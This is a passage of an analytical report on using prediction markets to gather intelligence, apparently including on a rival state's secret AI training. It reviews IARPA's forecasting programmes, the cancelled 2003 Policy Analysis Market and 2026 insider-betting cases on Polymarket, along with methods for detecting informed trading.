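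The source of Ignatius's figure is unclear. Fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so he may have heard about results from an earlier year. Good Judgment's staff say they don't know where the figure came from, and they concede that imprecise wording on their website added to the confusion. Some accounts are more careful. For example, *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) gives the margin as 25 to 30% and specifies that Good Judgment beat the classified market.

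Even so, amateurs using public sources did remarkably well against analysts with classified intelligence, and this is probably the best argument for not recruiting insiders. How far the result carries over to a secret AI programme depends on the questions. The classified market's administrators typically settled a question from reports by the BBC, Reuters or The Economist, so the event had to be one that journalists would notice. Classified intelligence probably helps less in predicting whether a president will resign than in working out what a ministry is doing in secret. Contract A is the first kind of question and Contract B is the second. Nobody has tested superforecasters against cleared analysts on anything like Contract B.

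### SciCast and the later programmes

ACE was about politics. The IARPA programme that came closest to questions about a rival's AI was SciCast, which covered science and technology and ran from 2013 to 2015, led by Hanson's university, George Mason. According to Ciocca and colleagues, it used techniques similar to ACE's, and its subject matter could help officials spot advances in weapons or new tools for bioterrorism and cyberattacks. Another IARPA programme, FUSE, developed software from 2010 to 2016 to look for emerging technologies in scientific papers and patents.

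The Good Judgment Project's success may not extend to technology. Its training relied on reference classes, and forecasters can count many past resignations, elections and ceasefires. But a laboratory's first model of a new kind has few precedents, and people can disagree about which ones are relevant.

IARPA's later programmes moved further from the simple tournament. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition (2016–2020) looked for ways to combine human forecasters with machines. FOCUS (2017–2021) dealt with counterfactual forecasts, about what would have happened if some event had gone differently. A government with an AI agreement would badly want such forecasts, to know whether State X would have trained larger models without the agreement. But no later event can settle such a question, so nobody could pay out on a contract about it or compute a Brier score in the ordinary way.

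### Why the agencies dropped the tools

The agencies hardly used what IARPA had built. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the classified market. No interviewee knew of any attempt to include prediction poll results in a finished report, although the agencies did circulate Good Judgment's training material.

Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had worked in national security, from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor. They sorted the interviewees' explanations into five categories, and an interviewee could count towards more than one.

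| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest | 56% |
| Doubt or ignorance about whether the tools work | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

Part of the bureaucratic trouble was that no office took lasting responsibility for the market. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took charge of it for a time and then returned it to IARPA, whose leaders decided that their job was to invent methods, not to run them. Analysts also had little to gain and something to lose from using the forecasts. A market gives no extra weight to rank, and one interviewee thought mid-level officials might have dreaded a system that recorded every time they were wrong.

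Many senior officials didn't much care about the numbers. One interviewee argued that few important decisions depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another complained that the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Several interviewees thought that a single powerful patron, such as an under-secretary with a budget, could have changed this.

One former analyst said he had thought the market was a pastime for colleagues "who did not have an actual job". The authors attributed such views mainly to a lack of information. But a sceptical analyst in 2019 would have had reasonable grounds to doubt that the tools worked, because the best-known comparison with traditional reports has the flaws that Mandel described.

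These percentages also need some caution because most of the interviewees were found through earlier forecasting projects or academic research, and Horowitz, a co-author, had been an investigator on the Good Judgment Project. The interviews were meant to explain why the agencies had neglected a good tool, not to test whether it was good. They are therefore a guide to what informed and mostly sympathetic people saw as the obstacles.

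Matheny gave Statecraft a similar but blunter explanation: hardly anyone likes "having your homework graded". He also mentioned what he called Hanson's cynical hypothesis, that leaders care more about protecting their status than about being right. That may be true, but critics also have better reasons for their objections. The Lowy Institute points out that an official who sees a market price can't tell whether traders acted on inside information or on the mood on social media. American analysts, by contrast, are supposed to state how confident they are in the evidence behind a probability.

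The institute's other objection matters more for secret AI programmes. A market inside the agencies works only if analysts from different desks can trade on the same question, but the agencies keep their most sensitive material in compartments, open only to people whose jobs require it. Suppose six people are cleared to know about a source in State X's main laboratory. If they trade on what the source has told them, the price may reveal it to thousands of colleagues who aren't supposed to know, but if they don't trade, the price will reflect only what everyone else has read.

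### Britain, Sweden and the prospects of a revival

Britain did better for a while. In 2020 its government opened Cosmic Bazaar, a platform for prediction polls inspired by the IARPA work. By April 2021, 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to figures that Ciocca and colleagues take from The Economist. By November the total was 19,000 forecasts. The platform held no secret material, and its only reward was a ranking by accuracy. Matheny said working analysts loved it, but he thought any such effort fades without protection from senior officials and its own budget.

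Cosmic Bazaar has since closed. Ingber reports this in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*, after an interview with Adam Siegel, whose company Cultivate Labs wrote software for the American intelligence market. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London may revive the work.

Ingber also describes a Swedish site called Glimt, where members of the public forecast the answers to questions from Ukrainian officials. According to Siegel, some of the results go into Ukraine's open-source analysis. Of the allied programmes, Glimt most clearly serves a government at war, and its forecasters have no secret information.

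In 2022 the United States planned to revive crowd forecasting in government. The National Intelligence Council backed a project called INFER, which took over a public forecasting site from Georgetown University and began with questions on AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and climate change. Two more platforms, for civil servants, the military and the intelligence agencies, were to follow that year. But Matheny later told Statecraft that he knew of no current American effort like the old crowdsourced one, and Ingber says the programme that let intelligence officers bet on classified knowledge has shut. There seems to be no public sign that Washington revived it in 2025 or 2026, though it could have done so in secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* urges the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to take up crowd forecasting, which suggests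 that the federation still sees a gap to fill.

### Whom these programmes could reach

IARPA designed its programmes to pool the judgement of amateurs and the knowledge of cleared analysts, not to reach insiders in a foreign state. The classified market admitted only government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance. One of them might have moved the price after reading an intercepted message about a hidden training run, but the market would have depended on existing intelligence collection to obtain that message.

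As with DAGGRE, a secret would also have earned its holder nothing extra. Researchers disagree about whether play money is good enough for ordinary forecasting. The Lowy Institute cites analysis showing that, outside sport, markets are more accurate when traders use cash. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) replies that he disproved this with an experiment more than 20 years ago, though he has made his living from prediction markets ever since. Points may well be enough to make a curious analyst read more carefully, but they give an engineer in State X no reason to risk prison.

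The Good Judgment Project took volunteers from around the world, so such an engineer could have signed up. She would have received the same $250 gift certificate whatever she knew, and her knowledge would have had little effect on the result. If 429 other people put the chance of a hidden training run at 10%, and she, having worked on it, put the chance at 95%, the equally weighted average would rise from 10% to 10.2%. The project's formula would then push the average away from 50%, giving a final forecast of 3.7%, compared with 3.6% if she had never joined. She could have had more effect by telling her teammates how she knew, but that would have made her an informant and left written evidence of it on an American university's website.

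## The moral case against: the Policy Analysis Market of 2003

In July 2003 two US senators accused the Policy Analysis Market, a Pentagon project that Hanson had helped to design, of offering people money for correctly predicting a war or a death. The Pentagon cancelled it the next morning, before it had opened. Nobody in the later IARPA programmes earned money from such predictions. A government that proposed Contract A or Contract B today would probably hear many of the same objections.

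### The plan

In *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, Hanson traces the project to Michael Foster of the National Science Foundation, who in 2000 persuaded DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to pay for work on prediction markets. Two firms won funding, which began in 2001. One was Net Exchange, founded by John Ledyard of Caltech, and it brought in Hanson and a colleague as subcontractors. DARPA later named the whole programme FutureMAP.

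The team had hoped to forecast instability worldwide but settled for the Middle East because the Economist Intelligence Unit, the research firm that would judge what had happened in each country, charged a high price. *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney, 2004) lists the eight countries as Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. For each country and quarter, traders would predict military activity, political instability, economic growth, and the extent of US military and financial involvement.

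*The Policy Analysis Market*, a June 2003 design paper by Polk, Hanson and colleagues, lists five other contracts that covered the wider world. Two of them counted deaths, one from terrorism and the other among American soldiers. Traders could also nominate "special events", yes-or-no questions about the near future, for the operators to approve or reject.

The market's most unusual feature was that people could bet on combinations of events. The website's example, which Looney reproduces, paired the overthrow of Jordan's monarchy with the survival of the Iraqi regime after a month of war. The prices in the example are invented.

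| | Iraqi regime survives | Iraqi regime falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchy overthrown | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

Dividing 0.30 by 0.50 gives a 60% chance that the monarchy would fall if the Iraqi regime held out, and dividing 0.05 by 0.50 gives a 10% chance if it didn't. Someone who knew Jordan well but had no idea how the war would go could trade on that difference alone. Hanson's team wanted the same kind of comparison for American policies, such as whether moving troops out of Saudi Arabia would make the country less stable.

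In the first trial, a dozen students traded for real money over a few days and completed only about a dozen trades, which Hanson calls "a serious failure". There were so many combinations on offer that two people presumably seldom wanted opposite sides of the same one. The team then tried Hanson's automatic market maker, which needs no second trader. In the laboratory, six traders set 255 separate prices in five minutes, enough to cover every combination of eight yes-or-no events, and this method was the most accurate of those tested. But the researchers had supplied the information that the students traded on, so the experiment couldn't show whether people who knew something about Syria would take part.

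The team had budgeted $50,000 for the market maker's losses, so it limited the size of each bet. The limit was a few tens of dollars according to Hanson's archive, but $100 according to the figure he gave at the time in Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future*. Trading was to begin on 1 September 2003 with a hundred testers, each given $100 to bet with, and the public would join in January. One commenter on Econlib (2005), a member of several betting exchanges, doubted that the team could have been ready, because its website had five plain pages and no sign of clearing arrangements or rules for disputes. Hanson replied that the team had built and tested a prototype and was well on the way with the rest.

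### The cancellation

The market belonged to DARPA's Information Awareness Office, which was already in trouble. John Poindexter, who ran the office, had been President Reagan's national security adviser. A jury had convicted him of lying to Congress over the Iran-Contra affair, though an appeals court overturned the verdict. His best-known project, Total Information Awareness, was meant to search private records such as credit card purchases for signs of terrorism. The Senate had voted to end the office's funding because of this project, but the House had not. Senator Ron Wyden, who led the campaign against the project, was looking for ways to win over the House when he and Senator Byron Dorgan came across the market's website.

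On Monday 28 July the two senators called a news conference, transcribed in *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003). They showed reporters a sample screen from the market's website, with examples that included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, a North Korean missile attack and the overthrow of Jordan's king. Wyden called the market a federal betting parlour on atrocities. He also said that he and Dorgan were relying on the website alone. DARPA at first defended the research, telling The Washington Times (2003) that markets were good at gathering "dispersed and even hidden information". But Dorgan said in Federal Document Clearing House's *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon* (2003) that the sample page disappeared from the site within a couple of hours.

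On Tuesday morning Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told a Senate committee that he had just read about the plan in the newspaper and that the Pentagon was ending it. The Washington Times reported that senior Republicans had also turned against it, and the Senate majority leader asked his colleagues not to fund it. DARPA's announcement, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), mentioned "recent concerns" but gave only practical reasons. DARPA's director wondered whether adversaries could manipulate the prices, and whether people would keep trading once the authorities used the market to prevent attacks.

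Hanson writes that Poindexter resigned the next day, but other sources suggest a slower departure. On 30 July an unnamed official said Poindexter would offer his resignation within a few weeks, according to The Washington Times. Nextgov's *Poindexter leaving DARPA* (2003) and CBS News' *Poindexter Quits Over Betting Flap* report that he submitted his letter in August and left on the 29th. In the letter he complained that a contractor had used "extremely bad examples" without approval. Congress closed his whole office in late September, according to a timeline kept by the digital-rights group EFF. Net Exchange still hoped to launch the market alone in spring 2004 (Route Fifty's *Terrorism futures market gets second lease on life* (2003)), but Looney, writing that year, thought the idea was dead.

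### Were the senators right about the market?

Hanson says the senators falsely accused his team of planning to take bets on individual terrorist attacks. The design partly supports his claim. Most contracts were about totals and averages for a whole country over three months, and Looney says assassinations were not officially among the likely markets.

But the senators had more evidence than Hanson's account suggests. DARPA's report to Congress, quoted in The Washington Times, described a pair of contracts, one of which "pays $1 if an attack takes place". The operators could have approved an assassination as a special event. Hanson describes the sample screen as a faint background with a few colourful examples, but the website also used the overthrow of Jordan's monarchy as its worked example of how to trade. Dorgan correctly said on 29 July that people would be able to bet on how many American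 soldiers would die; the design paper lists that contract.

The senators also made a mistake in the market's favour. Wyden assured reporters that the losers, not the government, would pay the winners, but because of the $50,000 subsidy, taxpayers would have paid part of the winnings.

Hanson complains that nobody in Congress asked the team whether the accusations were true. That seems a fair criticism of the day and a half in which the project was cancelled. However, Wyden said he had earlier written to ask for details of DARPA's research, including this programme, and received no answer.

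### Profiting from death

Wyden's main objection was that betting on terrorism is wrong. In *The Pentagon's Ill-Conceived Market*, a letter to The Washington Post, Dorgan (2003) called it "morally bankrupt" for a government agency to turn soldiers' deaths into a profitable game. He was answering two economists who had regretted the market's cancellation, and he accused them of sidestepping the moral question. He had a point, because evidence that the odds are accurate won't persuade someone who believes it is wrong to make money from a soldier's death.

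A better reply is that people already accept profits of this kind. Share prices fell after President Kennedy's assassination and the attacks of 11 September 2001, as Looney points out, and traders who had bet on a fall made money. An insurer that sells pensions for life makes more money when its customers die early. Dorgan's side can answer that these deaths are incidental to a business with some other purpose, whereas the contract on soldiers' deaths would have been about nothing else. That is a real difference, but it's hard to see why it should outweigh any lives the market might save, though in 2003 nobody could show that it would save any.

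### Betting on one's own attack

Tom Daschle, the Senate Democratic leader, argued that the market could cause the events it was supposed to predict. He said in *Trading in Death* (Congressional Record, 2003) that traders try to influence their investments, so somebody who had bet on an assassination would have a reason to carry it out. In the newspaper article *Terrorism* (2003), the Nobel laureate economist Stiglitz compared this to insuring a house for 110% of its value, which gives the owner a reason to burn it down.

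An assassin could have made little money from the market, even in Wyden's own example, where contracts cost 5 cents. A $100 stake would have bought 2,000 contracts, which would have paid $2,000 if the victim died, for a profit of $1,900. In practice the profit would have been smaller, because the market maker would have raised the price as the assassin bought. The assassin might have multiplied it by using friends' accounts, since only a bank would have known who the traders were, but it would still have been a poor reward for killing a head of state. Looney adds that terrorists could already trade shares or oil for much larger sums.

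So Daschle's argument fails against the market DARPA was building, but only because the bets were so small. Stiglitz complained that rich people could have insured themselves against terrorism while everyone else remained exposed, but this objection fails for the same reason, since nobody can insure much with $100.

Wyden also argued that anyone who knows an attack is coming should call the FBI, not buy contracts. This argument doesn't depend on the size of the bets. Defenders can say that some people will never call the FBI, and that a price movement is better than silence. But people who would otherwise have called might trade instead, and a phone call contains far more information than a price.

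### The government's name on the bet

Dorgan asked how the king of Jordan, an American ally, would feel on learning that the Pentagon was taking bets on his overthrow. Senator Richard Durbin asked how Congress would react if a foreign country opened betting on the assassination of American officials.

Intelligence agencies routinely estimate the chances of coups, and an Irish website, TradeSports, was taking bets on Saddam Hussein's removal months before the scandal, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Toward A Bettor Future* (2003). Neither fact really answers the senators' objection, because the agencies keep their estimates to themselves and TradeSports was a private business.

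As a compromise, Looney proposed taking the general background from public betting sites and letting government analysts, perhaps with a few chosen outsiders, trade on the sensitive questions in a closed market. This would have avoided offending the king of Jordan. Hanson's team had considered running its market inside the government, but it found legal obstacles to moving money between agencies according to who won, and no single agency was keen enough to take it on.

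### Can a market find a secret plot?

Stiglitz doubted that the market would work even if it were morally acceptable. He had studied the theory of such markets with the economist Sanford Grossman in the 1970s. Prices in crop and election markets can combine scattered knowledge, because farmers each know something about their own crop and voters know how they and their friends will vote. But only a handful of people know about a terrorist plot. If Poindexter thought that his first thousand traders would include them, Stiglitz wrote, "shouldn't these people be investigated rather than rewarded?"

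He also saw a dilemma over whether traders should be anonymous. If they are anonymous and few, someone can manipulate the price to create false alarm or false calm, a danger that Hanson's team was already studying in laboratory experiments. If they have to identify themselves, people who know about terrorism will stay away. The team's solution was to let the bank, but not DARPA, know the traders' names. This might have reassured a businessman in Amman, but a terrorist's cousin would still have worried that a subpoena would eventually force the bank to reveal his name.

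The possibility of prevention, which worried DARPA, makes matters worse. Suppose the cousin does buy contracts on an attack. The price rises, the police notice, and they stop the attack. Her contracts are then worthless, so she won't buy them if she foresees this.

Looney replied to most of this that the critics were attacking contracts the market was unlikely to offer. Plenty of people know something about Saudi economic growth or which prince is likely to take a throne. But he conceded that the market would have been much less useful on direct threats to national security. He also thought DARPA had put too much faith in efficient markets. Share prices had identified the right company after the *Challenger* disaster, but when the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, investors apparently remembered the earlier accident and sold shares in the company that then owned the maker of the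 booster rockets. Its shares fell by nearly 12%. Investigators came to suspect the foam insulation on the fuel tank, but shares in Lockheed Martin, which had made the tank, lost only about 3%.

### What informed journalists thought

Hanson later examined whether better-informed people had viewed the project more favourably. According to Econlib's summary of his working paper, *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market*, independent raters scored 396 pieces of press coverage on a seven-point scale from least to most favourable. Articles tended to be more favourable if they were longer, appeared later, ran in more prestigious publications, or mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge. News reports also tended to be more favourable than opinion pieces.

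Hanson concluded that policy had followed uninformed opinion. He was not a neutral judge, since the coverage concerned his own cancelled project, but he sensibly used independent raters. The pattern has other possible explanations. Reporters' sources with first-hand knowledge were presumably often members of Hanson's team. Critics had won by the second day and had little reason to keep writing, so the later articles may have come mostly from people who regretted the result. One commenter on Econlib suggested that it takes time to think of a justification for a bad idea.

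Even if the favourable journalists knew more, their extra knowledge was about how the market worked. That helps with Daschle's objection, because somebody who has heard of the $100 limit will worry less about assassins. It does little to answer Dorgan's, since a person can fully understand the market maker and still find a bet on soldiers' deaths disgusting.

### Contracts A and B

Contract A and Contract B can pay out without anyone dying, so the objection to profiting from death mostly does not apply. A bet on a software release is also unlikely to disgust people.

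Daschle's argument applies much better here. Suppose Contract A opens at 40 cents, with a subsidised market maker of the same size as in the earlier example (*b* = $100,000). An engineer at the laboratory bets against a release until the price falls to 5 cents, then makes sure the model misses the deadline. She gains about $46,000, although she would lose about $208,000 if the model came out in time. She would be especially tempted if the release were due two days before the deadline, because she would only need to find or create one bug to delay it long enough. Bets in favour of release could do more harm. A manager who had bought contracts might skip safety tests to meet the deadline, and somebody else might leak the model, hoping that a leak would count as a release.

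The sponsor could forbid the laboratory's staff to trade Contract A and lose little, since outsiders can forecast many public events reasonably well, but the same ban on Contract B would exclude the people whose knowledge the sponsor wants. The sponsor also cannot rely on tiny bets, the feature that made DARPA's market fairly safe. The insider in the earlier example stood to gain about $220,000, and the sponsor had chosen the subsidy to make her trade worthwhile.

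She couldn't order a secret training run by herself. But if her laboratory were training a model just below the agreed limit, she might keep it running for a few more days, buy contracts and then tip off the panel. She could also forge evidence. If the violation is real, though, her bet gives her a reason to send the panel genuine documents, because she is paid only if the panel finds it. DARPA's problem with prevention is also reversed here, because a rise in the price of Contract B might make the panel search harder and so improve her chance of being paid.

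Stiglitz's doubts are somewhat weaker for Contract B than for terrorism. A large training run needs chips, electricity and many engineers, so more people are likely to know about it than about a bomb plot. Those people would still be far fewer than the farmers who know something about the wheat harvest.

The king of Jordan's complaint, however, becomes more serious. State X would sign an agreement with the sponsor and then discover that the sponsor was offering State X's citizens money on the chance that the state was cheating. State X could call this bribery, with some justification, and might leave the agreement.

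The market could also endanger insiders, a risk that hardly came up in 2003. A sponsor who subsidises Contract B invites people in State X to risk prison, and in some countries execution. Intelligence officers do this to their sources too, but an officer knows whom to warn or help to escape. If the market protects the insider's identity as promised, the sponsor won't know who she is and can't help her if State X finds out.

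## The security case against: bets on military secrets

In 2003 nobody knew whether people who held military secrets would bet on them. In 2026 prosecutors in the United States and Israel accused several people of doing so on Polymarket.

These cases support a more practical objection than the senators' moral one. Polymarket's international exchange records every bet on a blockchain, a public ledger. In October 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, warned that hostile intelligence services could follow American troops' bets to anticipate movements, targets and timing (Stassis, 2026, *Pentagon cautions personnel against betting using insider information*).

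The warning suggests a broader argument against using markets to watch a closed rival. American and Israeli soldiers can easily get online, buy cryptocurrency and open a trading account. Officials in a closed state find this harder and may fear punishments worse than prison. If this makes them trade less, markets on secret matters will reveal more about the open state than about its rival.

### Venezuela: one soldier on trial

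On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. In April prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces master sergeant, with betting on the raid. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, Van Dyke had worked on the operation since about 8 December. He allegedly opened a Polymarket account on 26 December and, from the next day, made about 13 bets totalling $33,034. Each was a bet that by 31 January US forces would enter Venezuela, the US would invade, Maduro would lose power, or President Trump would invoke war powers. Van Dyke allegedly made $409,881.

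Prosecutors also say he tried to avoid detection. He withdrew most of the money on the day of the raid and moved most of his proceeds through a foreign cryptocurrency vault. Three days later, he asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming he had lost access to its email address.

Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026). Three of the five charges could depend on whether his contracts were "swaps", a type of financial contract that federal insider trading law covers, or just bets. At a hearing in October, his lawyers argued that Maduro's fall had no direct economic consequences, and the judge asked them to consider Venezuela's oil (Fisher, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*, 2026). She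 later refused to dismiss the case but left the question of whether the contracts were swaps for the trial.

Two of the defence's other arguments matter more for monitoring. Van Dyke's lawyers don't concede that he made the trades, but they suggest that public information could explain them. If so, the bets leaked nothing. The lawyers also say that he kept his secrecy agreements because he never disclosed details of the operation, but the judge has ruled that they can't present that argument to the jury as a defence to insider trading. Hegseth's warning implies that a bet can itself be a disclosure, and Van Dyke's agreements forbade revealing secrets by "conduct" as well as by words.

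According to NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported in August that US federal authorities were preparing to charge another serviceman, whom they suspect of making over $1 million on Polymarket. There seems to be no public record of a charge yet.

### Israel: a series of arrests

Israel acted before the United States did. On 12 February 2026, Israeli authorities announced that they had indicted a reservist and a civilian for betting on military operations, allegedly using classified information that reservists had seen on duty (Scheer, 2026, *Israel indicts reservist, civilian over betting on military operations*). JNS's *Israelis indicted on charges of gambling using classified information* puts the alleged winnings at hundreds of thousands of shekels.

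Reports conflict on whether the charges include security offences. JNS lists serious security offences, bribery and obstruction of justice, but Ynet's *IDF reservist, civilian charged with using state secrets to bet* reports that the indictment includes no national security charges. The National (2026) noted that the official statement didn't name the operations. In January the broadcaster Kan had reported that one user made about $150,000 from bets on Israeli operations during the 12-day war with Iran in June 2025.

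Prosecutors charged an air force officer in a similar case in May. He said he hadn't understood how serious it was because "the entire Israel Air Force is involved in gambling", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen*. The claim is worrying, though it comes from a defendant excusing his own conduct. In August the authorities arrested an air force major over bets on attacks in Iran and Yemen, on the lesser suspicion of breach of trust.

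### Iran: suspicious wallets and no names

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the hours before the attack, six newly created blockchain accounts bought contracts on a US strike by that date, some for as little as 10 cents each. *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, a paper by the law professors Mitts and Ofir, reports that they made about $1.2 million in total. One account, "Magamyman", first traded 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike, and made about $553,000.

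Similar bets had preceded the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Profiting from War*, written with the newspaper Der Standard, describes a user who began betting about ten hours before the attack, at odds of roughly one to ten. The user staked nearly $9,000 and won over $100,000. Another user was still betting an hour before the strike and won over $20,000. That user bet on the destruction of the Fordow nuclear site only after the bombs had fallen, which would fit someone who knew about the attack but not its results, or a gambler on a winning streak.

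The table compares the cases. None of them seems to have led to a conviction so far.

| Operation | When the bets began | Price paid | Profit | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture of Maduro, January 2026 | 7 days before | about 7 cents on average | $409,881 | One soldier charged, on trial |
| Strike on Iran, February 2026 | Hours before | from 10 cents | about $1.2 million (six wallets) | Suspicion, no named defendant |
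| Strike on Iran, June 2025 | About 10 hours before | about 10 cents | over $100,000 (one user) | Suspicion, no named defendant |
| Israeli operations (February indictment) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | hundreds of thousands of shekels | Two people indicted |

### How researchers look for insiders

Mitts says in Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading* that Van Dyke was unusually easy to trace because he used a personal email address. Mitts thinks most informed trading is difficult or impossible to detect, since an outsider can see that somebody made money but not what that person knew. Researchers therefore search the public ledger for suspicious patterns.

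Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each pairing of one wallet with one market on five signals:

- the bet was large compared with other people's bets;
- it was large compared with the wallet's usual bets;
- it was profitable;
- it came shortly before the event;
- the wallet's money was nearly all on one side.

They scored pairings because somebody may have inside knowledge of one event and none of any other.

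The screen flagged 210,718 pairings. These won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above chance, and earned about $143 million in anomalous profit. But profit is one of the five signals, so the screen is more likely to flag winners. The profit also averages only about $680 per pairing, which suggests that most of them were nothing like a soldier betting on a raid. Mitts told Columbia that he would also count a trader's own county-by-county model of the 2024 presidential election as non-public information, so a flagged pairing can reflect a trader's own research rather than stolen secrets.

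Mitts and Ofir call the $143 million "almost certainly a lower bound", because the screen leaves out selling and positions below $500, and misses insiders who deliberately keep their bets small. The figure may be a lower bound on unusual profits in general, but not necessarily on profits from secrets, since the screen also counts an unknown number of lucky or skilful traders.

*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes how Gomez-Cram and colleagues (2026) tried to separate skill from luck. For each of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, they randomly reversed the direction of its bets, event by event, 10,000 times, while keeping its choice of events, stakes, prices and timing the same. They counted an account as skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of the simulated profits. About 3% of accounts passed. Some would pass by luck, so the better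 evidence is that 44% of the accounts that looked skilled on one set of events also looked skilled on another. The figure for mutual fund managers is roughly 10%.

This method cannot detect someone who bets on a secret only once. If an account has bet on a single event, choosing the direction of the bet at random reproduces the real bet half the time, so half the simulated histories are as profitable as the real one. The researchers therefore tested only accounts that had traded on at least ten events. The method also cannot distinguish a trader who is good at predicting basketball from one who has access to war plans.

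Gomez-Cram and colleagues used a separate rule to find one-time insiders. It looks for new accounts that bet heavily on one event and then become inactive, and it flagged 1,950 accounts. Three of them had bet on Maduro's fall, and the profit of the largest matched the figure in Van Dyke's indictment to the dollar. That is encouraging, but it is only one match, and Van Dyke hasn't been convicted. Nobody knows how many of the other flagged accounts belong to innocent people.

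### The Information Leakage Score

Nechepurenko's own method examines the market's price instead of individual traders. The Information Leakage Score is

ILS = (*p*(news) − *p*(open)) / (*p*(final) − *p*(open)),

where *p*(open) is the opening price, *p*(news) is the price when the public first learns of the event, and *p*(final) is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a contract opens at 10 cents, reaches 40 cents just before the first news report and then pays out. Its score is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33, so a third of the total movement came before the news. The score doesn't show who moved the price, or whether they had a secret or had simply read the public signs well.

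*ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports largely negative results from a pilot study of 725 markets. The score depends on knowing when the news broke. When Nechepurenko estimated this from the time of settlement, the scores did not separate these markets from a control group. Markets that open close to certainty can also score highly when their prices barely move. For example, a contract that opens at 97 cents and drifts up to 98.5 before the news scores 0.5.

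The well-documented insider cases raise another difficulty because nearly all involve deadlines, as in "Will the United States strike Iran by 28 February?" The price of such a contract should fall as quiet days pass. If the risk of a strike is 1% a day, a contract should cost about 26 cents with 30 days left and just under 10 cents after 20 quiet days. If it still costs 26 cents by then, traders have become much more worried, even though the price chart would be flat. Nechepurenko has proposed a version of the score that corrects for this, using a constant daily risk for each type of event. Contract B also has a deadline, so anyone watching it would need the same correction.

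### The 152 wallets

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit research group, examined long-shot bets, which it defines as bets of at least $2,500 on an outcome priced at 35 cents or less. Across Polymarket, 14% of these bets won. The group's submission to American regulators reports win rates of 25% in political markets and 52% in military and defence markets. These percentages are more convincing than the win rates of flagged traders, because the group didn't choose the bets for having won.

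In August 2026 the Anti-Corruption Data Collective went further in *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*. It examined 78,496 long-shot bets from 12,355 wallets and looked for specialist wallets, which it called Orcas. These bet on only one or two types of market and won at least 75% of their long shots. It found 152 Orcas in military markets, with combined winnings of more than $8 million. More than half of all Orcas had made their first long-shot bet within two days of opening an account.

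The group acknowledges that some Orcas may just have been lucky. Because it selected them for winning, their success rate proves little by itself. The profile also misses people such as Van Dyke, the only American soldier publicly charged, who built up his position too slowly to be among the 152. The group wants Congress to ban military markets, which could bias its analysis, but Polymarket seems to have had similar suspicions. It had referred dozens of the accounts to the Justice Department before the group published its findings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Polymarket flags dozens of military insider trading cases to DOJ*.

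### What an observer could have seen in time

Most of these methods identify insiders after the event, when it is clear who won their bets. A government monitoring a rival needs to notice them beforehand. In the known cases, it would have learned little from the market price.

If Van Dyke held his contracts until they paid out, the indictment's figures imply that he paid at most 7.5 cents each, on average, for the winning ones. The market price therefore still implied that Maduro's removal was unlikely while a man who had helped to plan it was allegedly buying. An insider on an ordinary exchange has good reason to avoid pushing up the price, because each increase reduces her profit on the next contract and a sudden jump may attract investigators.

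The market price gave even less warning of the February strike on Iran. It was 17 cents, or 17%, about 71 minutes before the news. If it had started at 10 cents, the lowest price the six wallets paid, the basic Information Leakage Score would have been only 0.08. The suspected insiders' bets were probably too small to move the price much further. To make $1.2 million from contracts that cost between 10 and 17 cents, they would have needed to stake roughly $130,000 to $250,000. By comparison, Quartz reported that traders put more than $529 million into contracts on the timing of the strikes and the fate of Iran's supreme leader, though that total covers many contracts.

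Still, 17% was high for a contract with at most about a day left to run. Traders thought a strike was far more likely that day than on an ordinary one. But an observer could not have told whether insiders or public signs had pushed the odds up. More than two weeks earlier, The National had reported a surge in bets on a war between the United States and Iran.

The public ledger offered better clues than the price. An observer could have seen new wallets bet large sums on a strike within hours. Some traders apparently watch for such bets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* found that around major military events the Orcas bet first, then automated accounts and big professional traders bet the same way. Before the June 2025 strikes, one automated account followed an Orca's bet with $200,000 of its own. The group's co-founder, David Szakonyi, argues that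 if traders can react to such bets in real time, foreign intelligence agencies can too.

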